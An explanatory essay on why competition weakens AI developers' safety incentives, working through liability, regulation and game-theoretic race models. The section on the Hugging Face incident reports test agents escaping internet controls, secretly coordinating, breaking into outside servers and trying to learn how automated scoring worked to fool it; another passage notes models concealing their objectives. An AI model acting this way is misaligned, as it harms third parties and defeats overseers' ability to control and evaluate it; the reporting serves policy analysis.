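# Incentives and Appeals to Responsibility in the AI Race: Liability, Licensing and Shared Safety Commitments

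## What normally makes companies careful, and why it is weaker in AI

Only a few companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names four as the biggest: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices twice a year, covers these four and five others: Meta, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

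The people who run the four biggest of these companies say they want to develop AI carefully. Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, leaders of all four endorsed a slower pace of development. Why not simply hold developers to what they say?

Suppose some scientists write an open letter asking a developer's chief executive to test a new model for another month. This is exhortation, an appeal to conscience or a sense of responsibility that does not change what the developer stands to gain or lose. The extra month is still just as expensive, and rivals still gain a month. Now suppose a large hospital chain refuses to buy the model until it has seen the test results. The developer can now win a sale by testing for the extra month. The hospital chain has changed the developer's incentive structure, meaning the gains and losses that markets, law and rivals attach to each of its choices.

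In most industries, safety comes largely from incentives. Carmakers test brakes even if their executives don't care about safety, because bad brakes lose them customers, lawsuits and eventually the right to sell cars. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked whether the same pressures would work on AI companies and concluded that they looked weaker. Their analysis mostly assumes that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can make it true, but the assumption shows the worst case, in which safety gets no help from goodwill.

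### What caution costs

A developer that invests in safety has to pay for collecting and checking data, testing, research into social effects and sometimes new technical work. It may never recover the money through extra sales or avoided lawsuits. Safety work also takes time, and the delay may hurt the developer more than the expense. The first company to reach the market can lock in customers who would find switching inconvenient, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. Caution can also make a product less attractive, as when a self-driving car has to keep to a lower speed, and sometimes it means not selling the product at all.

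How much the delay hurts a company depends on how much being first is worth, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge they don't know. Companies that come second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think they often do better. If that holds in AI, companies have much less reason to rush. Askell and colleagues explicitly analyze the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

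In 2019 these costs were mostly hypothetical. By August 2026 OpenAI could put figures on some of them, after a serious security failure of its own. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also extended its automated monitoring of what models do during training and testing. It estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. A rival that skips the monitoring can use that computing power to get ahead.

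Refusing business is expensive too. Anthropic refused to agree that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

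### Customers, courts and regulators

A company normally has to weigh these costs against what carelessness would cost it. The first pressure to be careful comes from customers. If they know how safe a product is, and care, they will pay less for a dangerous one or go elsewhere, and a company with a bad record also loses its reputation. If companies and buyers both had perfect information about expected harm and markets worked well, companies would spend exactly as much on safety as society would want.

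AI buyers have far from perfect information about the products they buy. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who cannot inspect aviation software. Buyers of complex AI models are in a worse position, because even the people who build neural networks struggle to explain why they produce a given output. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor plan if one of the early failures might be catastrophic or irreversible.

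Buyers have more information about AI safety than they had in 2019. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades to put companies' reputations at stake. In its summer 2026 results, the best mark was a C+, for Anthropic, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index, described in its *Toward a safer future* (2026), that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including when users try common tricks to get round a refusal, while still answering harmless ones. The index helps someone choosing a model for a customer-service desk, but it covers only one narrow kind of safety. Scores and grades change companies' incentives only if buyers act on them.

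Even perfectly informed customers would not push companies to be careful enough, because they care mainly about harm to themselves. Economists use the word externality for a harm or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction and so does not enter the company's accounts. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Failed brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers as well as the customers in the car. In an invented example, a repair costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, $2.5 million of which would fall on pedestrians. The repair is worth making, but a carmaker that answers only to its customers saves a net $500,000 by skipping it.

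Many AI systems can harm people who did not buy them. Courts buy software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, and the defendants suffer from its errors. A faulty system running part of a power grid could hurt millions of people who never bought anything from its developer.

Liability law exists partly to close this gap, by making the company pay for harm to the pedestrians as well. It works best when it is clear who caused the harm and the damages are small enough to pay. With some AI harms, it is unclear who is responsible. If people stop trusting what they read online, for example, they may not know which developer to sue, and people not yet born cannot sue at all. Other harms may be too large for anyone to pay for. A company that can lose no more than it owns has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. Insurance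 may not fix this. According to Nolan, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Regulators can act before harm happens, which courts generally can't, but they need to understand what they are regulating. In 2019 Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI and doubted that good rules would be easy to develop. Companies can move abroad, so countries may compete to offer the lightest rules. A regulator who cannot measure how risky a system is will also tend to be too strict or too lax, and measuring risk is still hard. Anthropic warns in its share-sale filing that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to tell how well they are aligned (roughly, whether they behave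 as intended) may decline as a result, which would make it hard for outside regulators to tell too.

The amount of regulatory activity has changed a great deal since then. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills on frontier AI before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation programme, and let the government block dangerous models. None is law yet, but a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

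Fast progress in AI weakens these pressures. Customers and courts respond after something has gone wrong, so they discipline a company only if it expects to still exist and be within their reach by then. Askell and colleagues worried that a sudden leap in capability could put one company so far ahead that neither would matter much to it, and that fast but steady progress might have the same effect. There is now little dispute that progress is fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use. He compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

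### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

The argument so far would apply even to a developer with no rivals. Competition makes things worse, because rivals can use the time a company spends on safety work to get ahead. If one company cuts its testing to go faster, the others can expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut too. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each company's cuts increase the pressure on its rivals to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues modelled this process mathematically in 2016. The companies may end up in much the same positions as if they had all stayed careful, but with more dangerous products.

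Racing on safety is a collective action problem: all would gain if all held back, but each expects to gain by not holding back. A stricter definition, from the philosopher Jon Elster, requires that each would gain by not holding back *whatever the others do*. Askell and colleagues deliberately weaken this to what each expects the others to do, which leaves room for a developer that would willingly be careful if it believed its rivals would be too. Some collective action problems benefit the public, such as a price war, which lowers prices for shoppers. Racing on safety is more like pollution, because outsiders suffer much of the harm.

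Drug companies generally do not skip safety trials, even though being first to market is worth a great deal of money to them. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that older industries have been made to bear more of the cost of their failures. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and the market together raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept. They argue for this explanation but do not test it, and they leave open others, for instance that pursuing a large technical lead is not the best strategy in such races.

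If they are right, drug makers need not be any more conscientious than AI developers. Drug makers compete above a minimum standard, and a firm that fell below it would lose more than it gained. The minimum for AI developers is lower, and they describe the resulting pressure themselves. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In its October filing, it told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and conceded that capabilities might therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, *Anthropic's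 IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). This reasoning is convenient for Anthropic, but a sincere company in a collective action problem would be expected to say the same thing, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is sincere.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes internal tests in July 2026 of how well several OpenAI models could break into software. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained some private data. No human had directed them to do this. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity.

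OpenAI took over a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. The break-in happened on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on the 16th. On the 17th OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected, according to the company's technical report (cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI found on the 20th that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

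METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, conducted an outside inquiry in addition to OpenAI's own. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack. Many had been given unintentionally impossible tasks. Their main aim at Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

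The incident closely fits the 2019 argument. OpenAI already had strong safeguards for the models it sells, but had not extended them to these tests. It later found that the set-up its ChatGPT customers get could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The incident is only limited evidence for the argument, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards in order to see what the models could do, and it was already monitoring many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents. Still, the harm was close to a pure externality, since it came from a model that nobody could buy and fell on a company that had no part in the test.

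Incentives also make a company careful only about the risks it knows it is taking. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". The training pause that August was the first time it had halted any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, and also cited Astra, a then unreleased model whose hacking abilities worried it. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine. But he said in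 Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that how long such efforts lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify from the inside.

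## How a race lowers spending on safety

An invented game shows how a rival can push a developer into cutting safety work, even if the developer's managers would prefer not to. Two equally good developers are building similar AI models. Each can be careful and keep up an agreed level of safety work, or be hasty and cut that work to go faster. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table gives one developer's payoff, which can be thought of as profit, and applies equally to its rival.

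| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 6 | 1 |
| **Developer is hasty** | 8 | 4 |

If the rival is careful, a hasty developer earns 8 instead of 6, because it gets to market first and takes some of the rival's customers. If the rival is hasty, a hasty developer earns 4 instead of 1, because a careful one would fall far behind. Haste therefore earns more whatever the rival does. Both developers choose it and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 6 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs leave out any harm to outsiders, who would have their own reasons to want both developers to be careful.

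Now suppose that haste carries a penalty, F, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a sale lost because the hospital chain refuses to buy an untested model. The calculation uses the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of incurring it, so a fine of 10 that a regulator imposes one time in four counts as 2.5.

A penalty below 2 lowers the developers' profits but doesn't make them more careful. If the penalty F is 1, a hasty developer earns 7 against a careful rival and 3 against a hasty one, while a careful developer would earn 6 and 1. Both developers therefore stay hasty and earn 3 each. A penalty above 3 makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does.

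When the penalty F is between 2 and 3, the developers are in a coordination game, in which each does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If F is 2.5, for example, haste earns 5.5 against a careful rival, less than the 6 for caution, but 1.5 against a hasty rival, more than the 1 for caution. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, caution earns 1 + 5p on average and haste earns 1.5 + 4p, so caution is the better choice if p is more than one half. For any F in this range, caution is better when p and F add up to more than 3. Each developer must therefore be more than 10% sure that the other will be careful if the penalty is 2.9, and more than 90% sure if it is 2.1.

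### Five factors that make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues made the same kind of table with letters in place of numbers, and used it to identify five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate. Cooperating here means being careful on the understanding that others will be too. Each factor matches one number in the game.

| Factor | Number in the game | Effect of changing that number alone |
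|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the chance that the rival is careful | Even at 100%, haste still earns 2 more |
| Shared upside | 6, when both are careful | Above 8, the game becomes a coordination game |
| Low exposure | 1, for being careful alone | Above 4, caution pays against a hasty rival only |
| Low advantage | 8, for being hasty alone | Below 6, the game becomes a coordination game |
| Shared downside | 4, when both are hasty | Below 1, caution pays against a hasty rival only |

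Trust alone doesn't help here, because a developer certain that its rival will be careful still gets a higher payoff from being hasty. Reducing exposure can even backfire. If the payoff for being the only careful developer were 5 instead of 1, each developer would want to do the opposite of its rival, so the more it trusted the rival to be careful, the more attractive haste would be. Askell and colleagues exclude such games from their claim that trust helps.

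Most real pressures change two payoffs at once. Customers who pay extra for safe products raise the payoffs for safety (6 and 1), and customers who pay less for unsafe ones lower the payoffs for haste (8 and 4). Liability and regulation also lower the payoffs for haste, as F does. An open letter changes none of the four payoffs unless the developer's conscience makes haste less rewarding.

Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small cut in safety is more likely to decide who comes first. Disagreement about risk also makes it harder. A company that thinks its models are harmless sees little danger in rushing, and a more worried company that knows this will expect to be the only one taking care.

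### Racing to the precipice

The game allows only two developers and two levels of care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows any number of teams, each of which can choose any level of safety. Most later models build on this one.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' safety levels don't matter, because those teams never finish.

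For example, a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.9 scores −0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.4 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.2 and then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

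The first case assumes that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Research groups in 2013 were in a similar position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has only added ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, teams choose total safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

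If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. With a lead of Δ, it can set safety as high as Δ/e, and the second team still has nothing to gain by taking more risk to catch up.

With μ = 1, so that differences in skill and in caution can matter equally, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

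| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the danger. So does a higher μ, which makes skill matter more, because cutting corners gains a team little when skill decides the race. When μ is close to 0, no team takes any precautions. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

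Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Once teams have some information, more can help or hurt. At low enmity, as the table shows, it can be safer for every team to know all teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. Developers publish benchmark scores for the models they release, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column than to the left. The finding concerns rivals' capability, so it doesn't support secrecy about safety. Learning that a rival is careful raises p in the worked game, which can only help once the penalty is large enough. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy about capability can get in the way of building trust.

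They suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks gains a team little, although they think this depends mostly on the technology. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity between teams by having them share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge into joint projects, which would also reduce the number of teams.

### Are more rivals worse?

More competitors can also make a race safer, according to *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In the model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions help a player compete, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

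All the players end up with equally loose restrictions. The loosest player determines the risk, so a stricter player can relax its own restrictions to match and improve its chances of winning without adding any danger. The player that most wants to win therefore sets the level for everyone. If a small technical edge nearly guarantees victory, all the players drop their restrictions entirely, even if they value winning far less than avoiding a catastrophe.

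A race is worst with two players, at least when they value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. With more players, being slightly more reckless is less likely to change who wins. The effect on a player's chances of winning is proportional to (n − 1)/n², where n is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

The two models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In the Armstrong race, a team's recklessness matters only if it wins. A team with more rivals wins less often, so its recklessness is less likely to harm it. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player endangers everyone whether it wins or not, so adding rivals reduces the rewards of recklessness but leaves the danger. The Hugging Face break-in looks more like Polborn's case, since an unreleased AI model did most of the damage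 and no one had to win the race for that to happen. But it was a small incident, and a disaster that only the world's most advanced system could cause would look more like Armstrong's.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In their model, spreading the same total resources over more companies puts more of the total into speed and makes AGI more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

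They also find that a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies in the race is below a critical level. Above that level, companies still race, but they cut safety so far that achieving AGI has negative expected value even for the winner.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI that works is worth 10 to the company that builds it and nothing to its rival. A catastrophe is worth −30 to each company, and there is a 30% chance of one whoever builds the AGI. Building it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so a company with no rival would not build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out still faces the catastrophe and can expect −9. Joining the race with an even chance of winning raises that to −5.5, so the company does better by joining, even though it still expects a large loss.

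Dziuda gives the same explanation in a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. They think it helps explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Rules that bind everyone would relieve a company of the pressure to cut safety, so its leaders could ask for them without being either public-spirited or hypocritical.

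The model supports four kinds of policy, each in some circumstances only:

- **Mergers.** Fewer companies means a smaller share of resources going into speed. This cuts against the usual view that more competition is better for the public.
- **Limits on resources such as computing power.** Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the critical number. In a crowded race, the extra resources make catastrophe more likely. With few companies, they can make it less likely, because each company can afford more safety work as well as more speed. A cap on computing power could therefore do harm in an industry with few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.
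- **Commitment.** If one company can convincingly bind itself to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.
- **A cautious public competitor.** A government project that puts safety before speed offers a safer route to AGI, and can lead private companies to be more careful as well.

A regulator would have to know which side of the critical number the industry is on before choosing between these, particularly before capping computing power. The answer depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, the questions experts disagree about most.

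Commitment also has a different effect in the economists' model than in the worked game. Companies in the model can adjust how hard they push, and a slower rival gives them less reason to push hard. In the worked game, a developer that commits to caution gets 1 while its rival gets 8. Rushing gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so one-sided caution achieves nothing until a penalty above 2 changes the payoffs.

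### When competition delays release

Competition does not always make companies release products sooner. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies over two periods, each deciding whether to release a product now or test it first. A company can release in the first period and learn from experience whether its product is safe, or it can wait and run tests, which may miss a fault. If a released product turns out to be unsafe, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A company that releases first keeps more than half the market when a rival arrives later.

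Suppose a single company's product has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe product earns 1 per period and an unsafe one costs 5 in liability, so releasing it for one period loses 0.2 on average. Over two periods, releasing at once is worth 0.6, because the company keeps selling a safe product and withdraws an unsafe one after the first period. Spending the first period on testing is worth 0.7 if the tests catch 90% of faults, so the company waits, but only 0.3 if they catch half, so it releases at once. Better tests can therefore lead a company to wait even when no one requires it to.

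Now add a rival with the same prospects, and give both companies perfect tests. Suppose that a company that releases first keeps 80% of the market, and that the products are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The equations of Choi and colleagues then give these payoffs:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Company releases early** | 0.44 | 0.30 |

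This is a smaller version of the game worked through earlier. Each company does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, but both would rather both wait than both release early.

If the two products' faults are instead unrelated, two companies that wait get 0.48 each, and a company that releases early while its rival waits gets 0.472. Waiting is now the best choice if the rival waits. If the rival releases early, a company gets 0.38 by also releasing early and 0.288 by waiting. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome of such a coordination game a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

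Similar products make the race worse because if one is safe, the other probably is too, and that is when a head start is most valuable. If the rival's product fails its tests, it never reaches the market, and there was no need to hurry. This matters for AI because developers build their models in much the same way.

Similarity between products can also delay their release. When tests are poor and the products share faults, a company can learn a lot from letting its rival release first. Each may then wait, even when their combined earnings would be higher if both released at once. For a given first-mover advantage, moderate risk leads to a race to the bottom, higher risk leads to too much waiting, and very high risk keeps everyone out of the market.

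Choi and colleagues recommend two steps. The first is to make each company liable for the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit, so that what is best for the companies together is also best for society. If customers gain 2 for every 1 the company earns, it gets a third of the benefit and should pay for a third of the harm. The second step is to stop the companies undercutting each other, by shrinking the first-mover advantage and making their technologies less alike. Choi and colleagues doubt that governments have good tools for this, so they see a case for direct, risk-based regulation, such as the EU's AI Act.

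All of this assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm. The assumption is reasonable for a bad medical chatbot but not for a model that has copied itself elsewhere. If a company can't withdraw a product, it has much less reason to learn about it by releasing it.

### Is AI really a race?

These models mostly assume that winning the race is worth a lot. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, thinks people too easily infer this from companies' hurry. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) imagines several cities dragging wooden horses through their gates, each anxious to get its horse in before its enemies do. Some of the horses may hold treasure and some may hold soldiers, so seeing other cities pull theirs in gives a city little reason to do the same.

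The distinction matters to her because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else and not seeking an agreement, since rivals will supposedly never stop. Both justifications fail if the rivals have misjudged their own interests. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, written for Time in 2023, she pointed out that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of this one may be the AI. Whether a developer gains by hurrying depends on factors such as how much a slower pace improves safety and how bad it would be to come second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that racing is against even the likely winner's interests.

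A forum essay of August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be for a side to prefer that nobody builds superintelligent AI. Suppose neither side gains or loses anything if nobody builds it, while a side that builds it alone gains W if it succeeds and loses D in a catastrophe. That side prefers that nobody builds it when the chance of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, and 10% if it would be nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, and an agreement to hold back can last if each side can check that the other is keeping it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) similarly finds that cooperation between two countries deciding whether to speed up becomes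 more stable when the perceived downsides of AGI exceed the advantage of being first.

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that making a catastrophe worse does not slow the race. A catastrophe would harm both sides whoever caused it, so a company counts the same harm whether it deploys or waits, and the harm does not affect its decision. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe only enlarges the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which companies deploy even though they should expect to lose by it.

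The earlier example, with a prize of 10 and a 30% risk of a catastrophic loss of 30, shows where the two sides disagree. If the rival is certain to build, staying out is worth −9 and racing −5.5. That gap of 3.5 would be the same if the loss were 3,000, so Tan is right about that case. But if the rival holds back, staying out is worth 0 and racing −2. A company should therefore stay out if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above about 64%. If the loss doubles to 60, that threshold falls to about 24%. So a worse catastrophe does discourage racing, provided there is some chance that the rival will hold back too.

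Tan replies that models like that of Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race begins, and that once it starts, each side has to assume the other is accelerating. He also expects "warning shots", disasters short of ending civilisation, to make no difference, because the winner would still take everything. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 fits this prediction poorly, though it was short and had other causes too. Tan proposes private liability for unsafe deployment and an arrangement under which the winner shares its prize. Both would change the payoffs, whereas fear cannot change them in his model.

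A weaker first-mover advantage would also greatly reduce the pressure to race. If followers could copy so easily that the payoff from being hasty alone fell from 8 to 6.5, a penalty just above 0.5 would make mutual caution stable. But Choi and colleagues list several reasons to expect a strong advantage in AI. Users are slow to switch, and they generate data that improve the model they use. A lab with better internal models can also use them to build the next generation faster. Other economists think the data advantage is weaker where rivals can get similar data or where additional data soon stop improving a model much. The advantage from AI-assisted research seems harder to dismiss, because it grows as the models improve.

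Some developers may also be hurrying because they think the risk is small and the benefits are enormous. They would then want to go fast even with no rivals, and no agreement between competitors would slow them down. In September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest developers jointly endorsed a slower pace, which is some evidence against this explanation. Companies that were happy with their speed would have little reason to ask for a general slowdown, though endorsing one is easy.

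### Assumptions that carry the results

All of these models assume that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage against its rivals. In Polborn's 2025 model, restraint hurts a developer only by making its technology weaker, while in most of the others it slows the developer down. OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as whatever it monitors, which suggests that safety work often slows a developer down. This is less true of work that also makes an AI system more reliable and so easier to sell. A developer would do some of that work for profit, and the models barely cover it.

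The worked game also assumes that developers decide how careful to be. Askell and colleagues point out that a company can fail to cooperate without meaning to, because it did not foresee the consequences of underinvesting in safety. The Hugging Face break-in, which nobody at OpenAI intended, was a failure of this kind. A penalty can still give a company a reason to look harder for such problems. In practice, caution also comes in degrees, so rivals may disagree in good faith about whether a company has kept its word.

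Assuming that companies play only once, or that the race has a finish line, makes the game look bleaker than it is, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward caution and punish haste. Askell and colleagues think AI may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would give developers more chances to respond to each other. Developers would still have reason to hurry while the gaps between them were small. But perpetual races tend to leave one company far in front, and a company with a long lead has less need to trade safety for speed.

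Lastly, the game treats the two developers as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption in a model of two countries that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Fear of catastrophe takes the place of the penalty, and three of the outcomes match the ranges of F: both sides race, both pause if they trust each other, or both pause regardless. The fourth outcome requires one side to be ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake. A penalty large enough to make the leading company careful may therefore be too small for the company behind it, since the leader's caution gives that company a chance to overtake.

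## Why appeals to conscience lose force, and what they still achieve

In the worked game, conscience acts like a penalty that a developer imposes on itself. Suppose an open letter convinces one developer's managers that haste is wrong, and being hasty would now feel to them like a loss of more than 3. They will stay careful whatever their rival does. If the letter doesn't persuade the rival, the rival is hasty and earns 8, while the careful developer earns 1. If haste feels like a loss of only 2.5, the managers are careful only while they think the rival is more likely than not to be careful too, so they will be hasty if the rival plainly doesn't care.

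Appeals to conscience become less effective as the number of rivals grows. Suppose caution makes sense to a developer only if all its rivals are careful, and an appeal has an independent 80% chance of persuading each rival to be careful. The chance that all of them are careful is 80% with one rival, 51% with three, and 17% with eight.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, described the same problem among ice hockey players. After a stick injured Teddy Green's brain in 1969, one player told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the others didn't. He said nobody would mind if the league made them all do it. Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken that he announced he would wear a helmet from then on, but Schelling notes that he did not. A helmet mainly protects the person wearing it, whereas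 much of the benefit of a developer's caution goes to other people.

Schelling also defined k, the size of the smallest group that would gain by holding back together even if everyone else carried on. If k is the whole group, only a unanimous agreement is worth joining. If k is smaller, an appeal can succeed without persuading everyone, although those who ignore it do better still. The worked game has two players and k is 2, so an appeal must persuade both. Among real developers, one that is years behind could probably ignore an appeal without tempting the leaders to hurry, but one that is weeks behind could not.

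### What competition does to scruples

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a paper about population growth, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) argued that relying on conscience gradually eliminates it. If a society asks people to have fewer children, those with a conscience comply and the others don't, so conscientious parents raise a smaller share of the next generation. Conscience would disappear this way only if parents passed it on to their children, and only over many generations.

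Markets can select against caution much faster. If both developers in the worked game spend their earnings on computing power, the hasty one can buy eight times as much for its next model. Investors then have reason to move to the hasty developer for returns, and researchers and customers have reason to move there for the best models. The industry becomes less careful even if no manager has changed their mind about safety.

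Hardin's remedy was coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to. Societies do not prevent bank robbery by appealing to robbers' sense of responsibility, and they do not make taxes voluntary, because that would favour people without a conscience. He thought that asking for responsibility without such coercion leaves people facing open blame if they refuse, and suspecting that others will privately think them fools if they comply.

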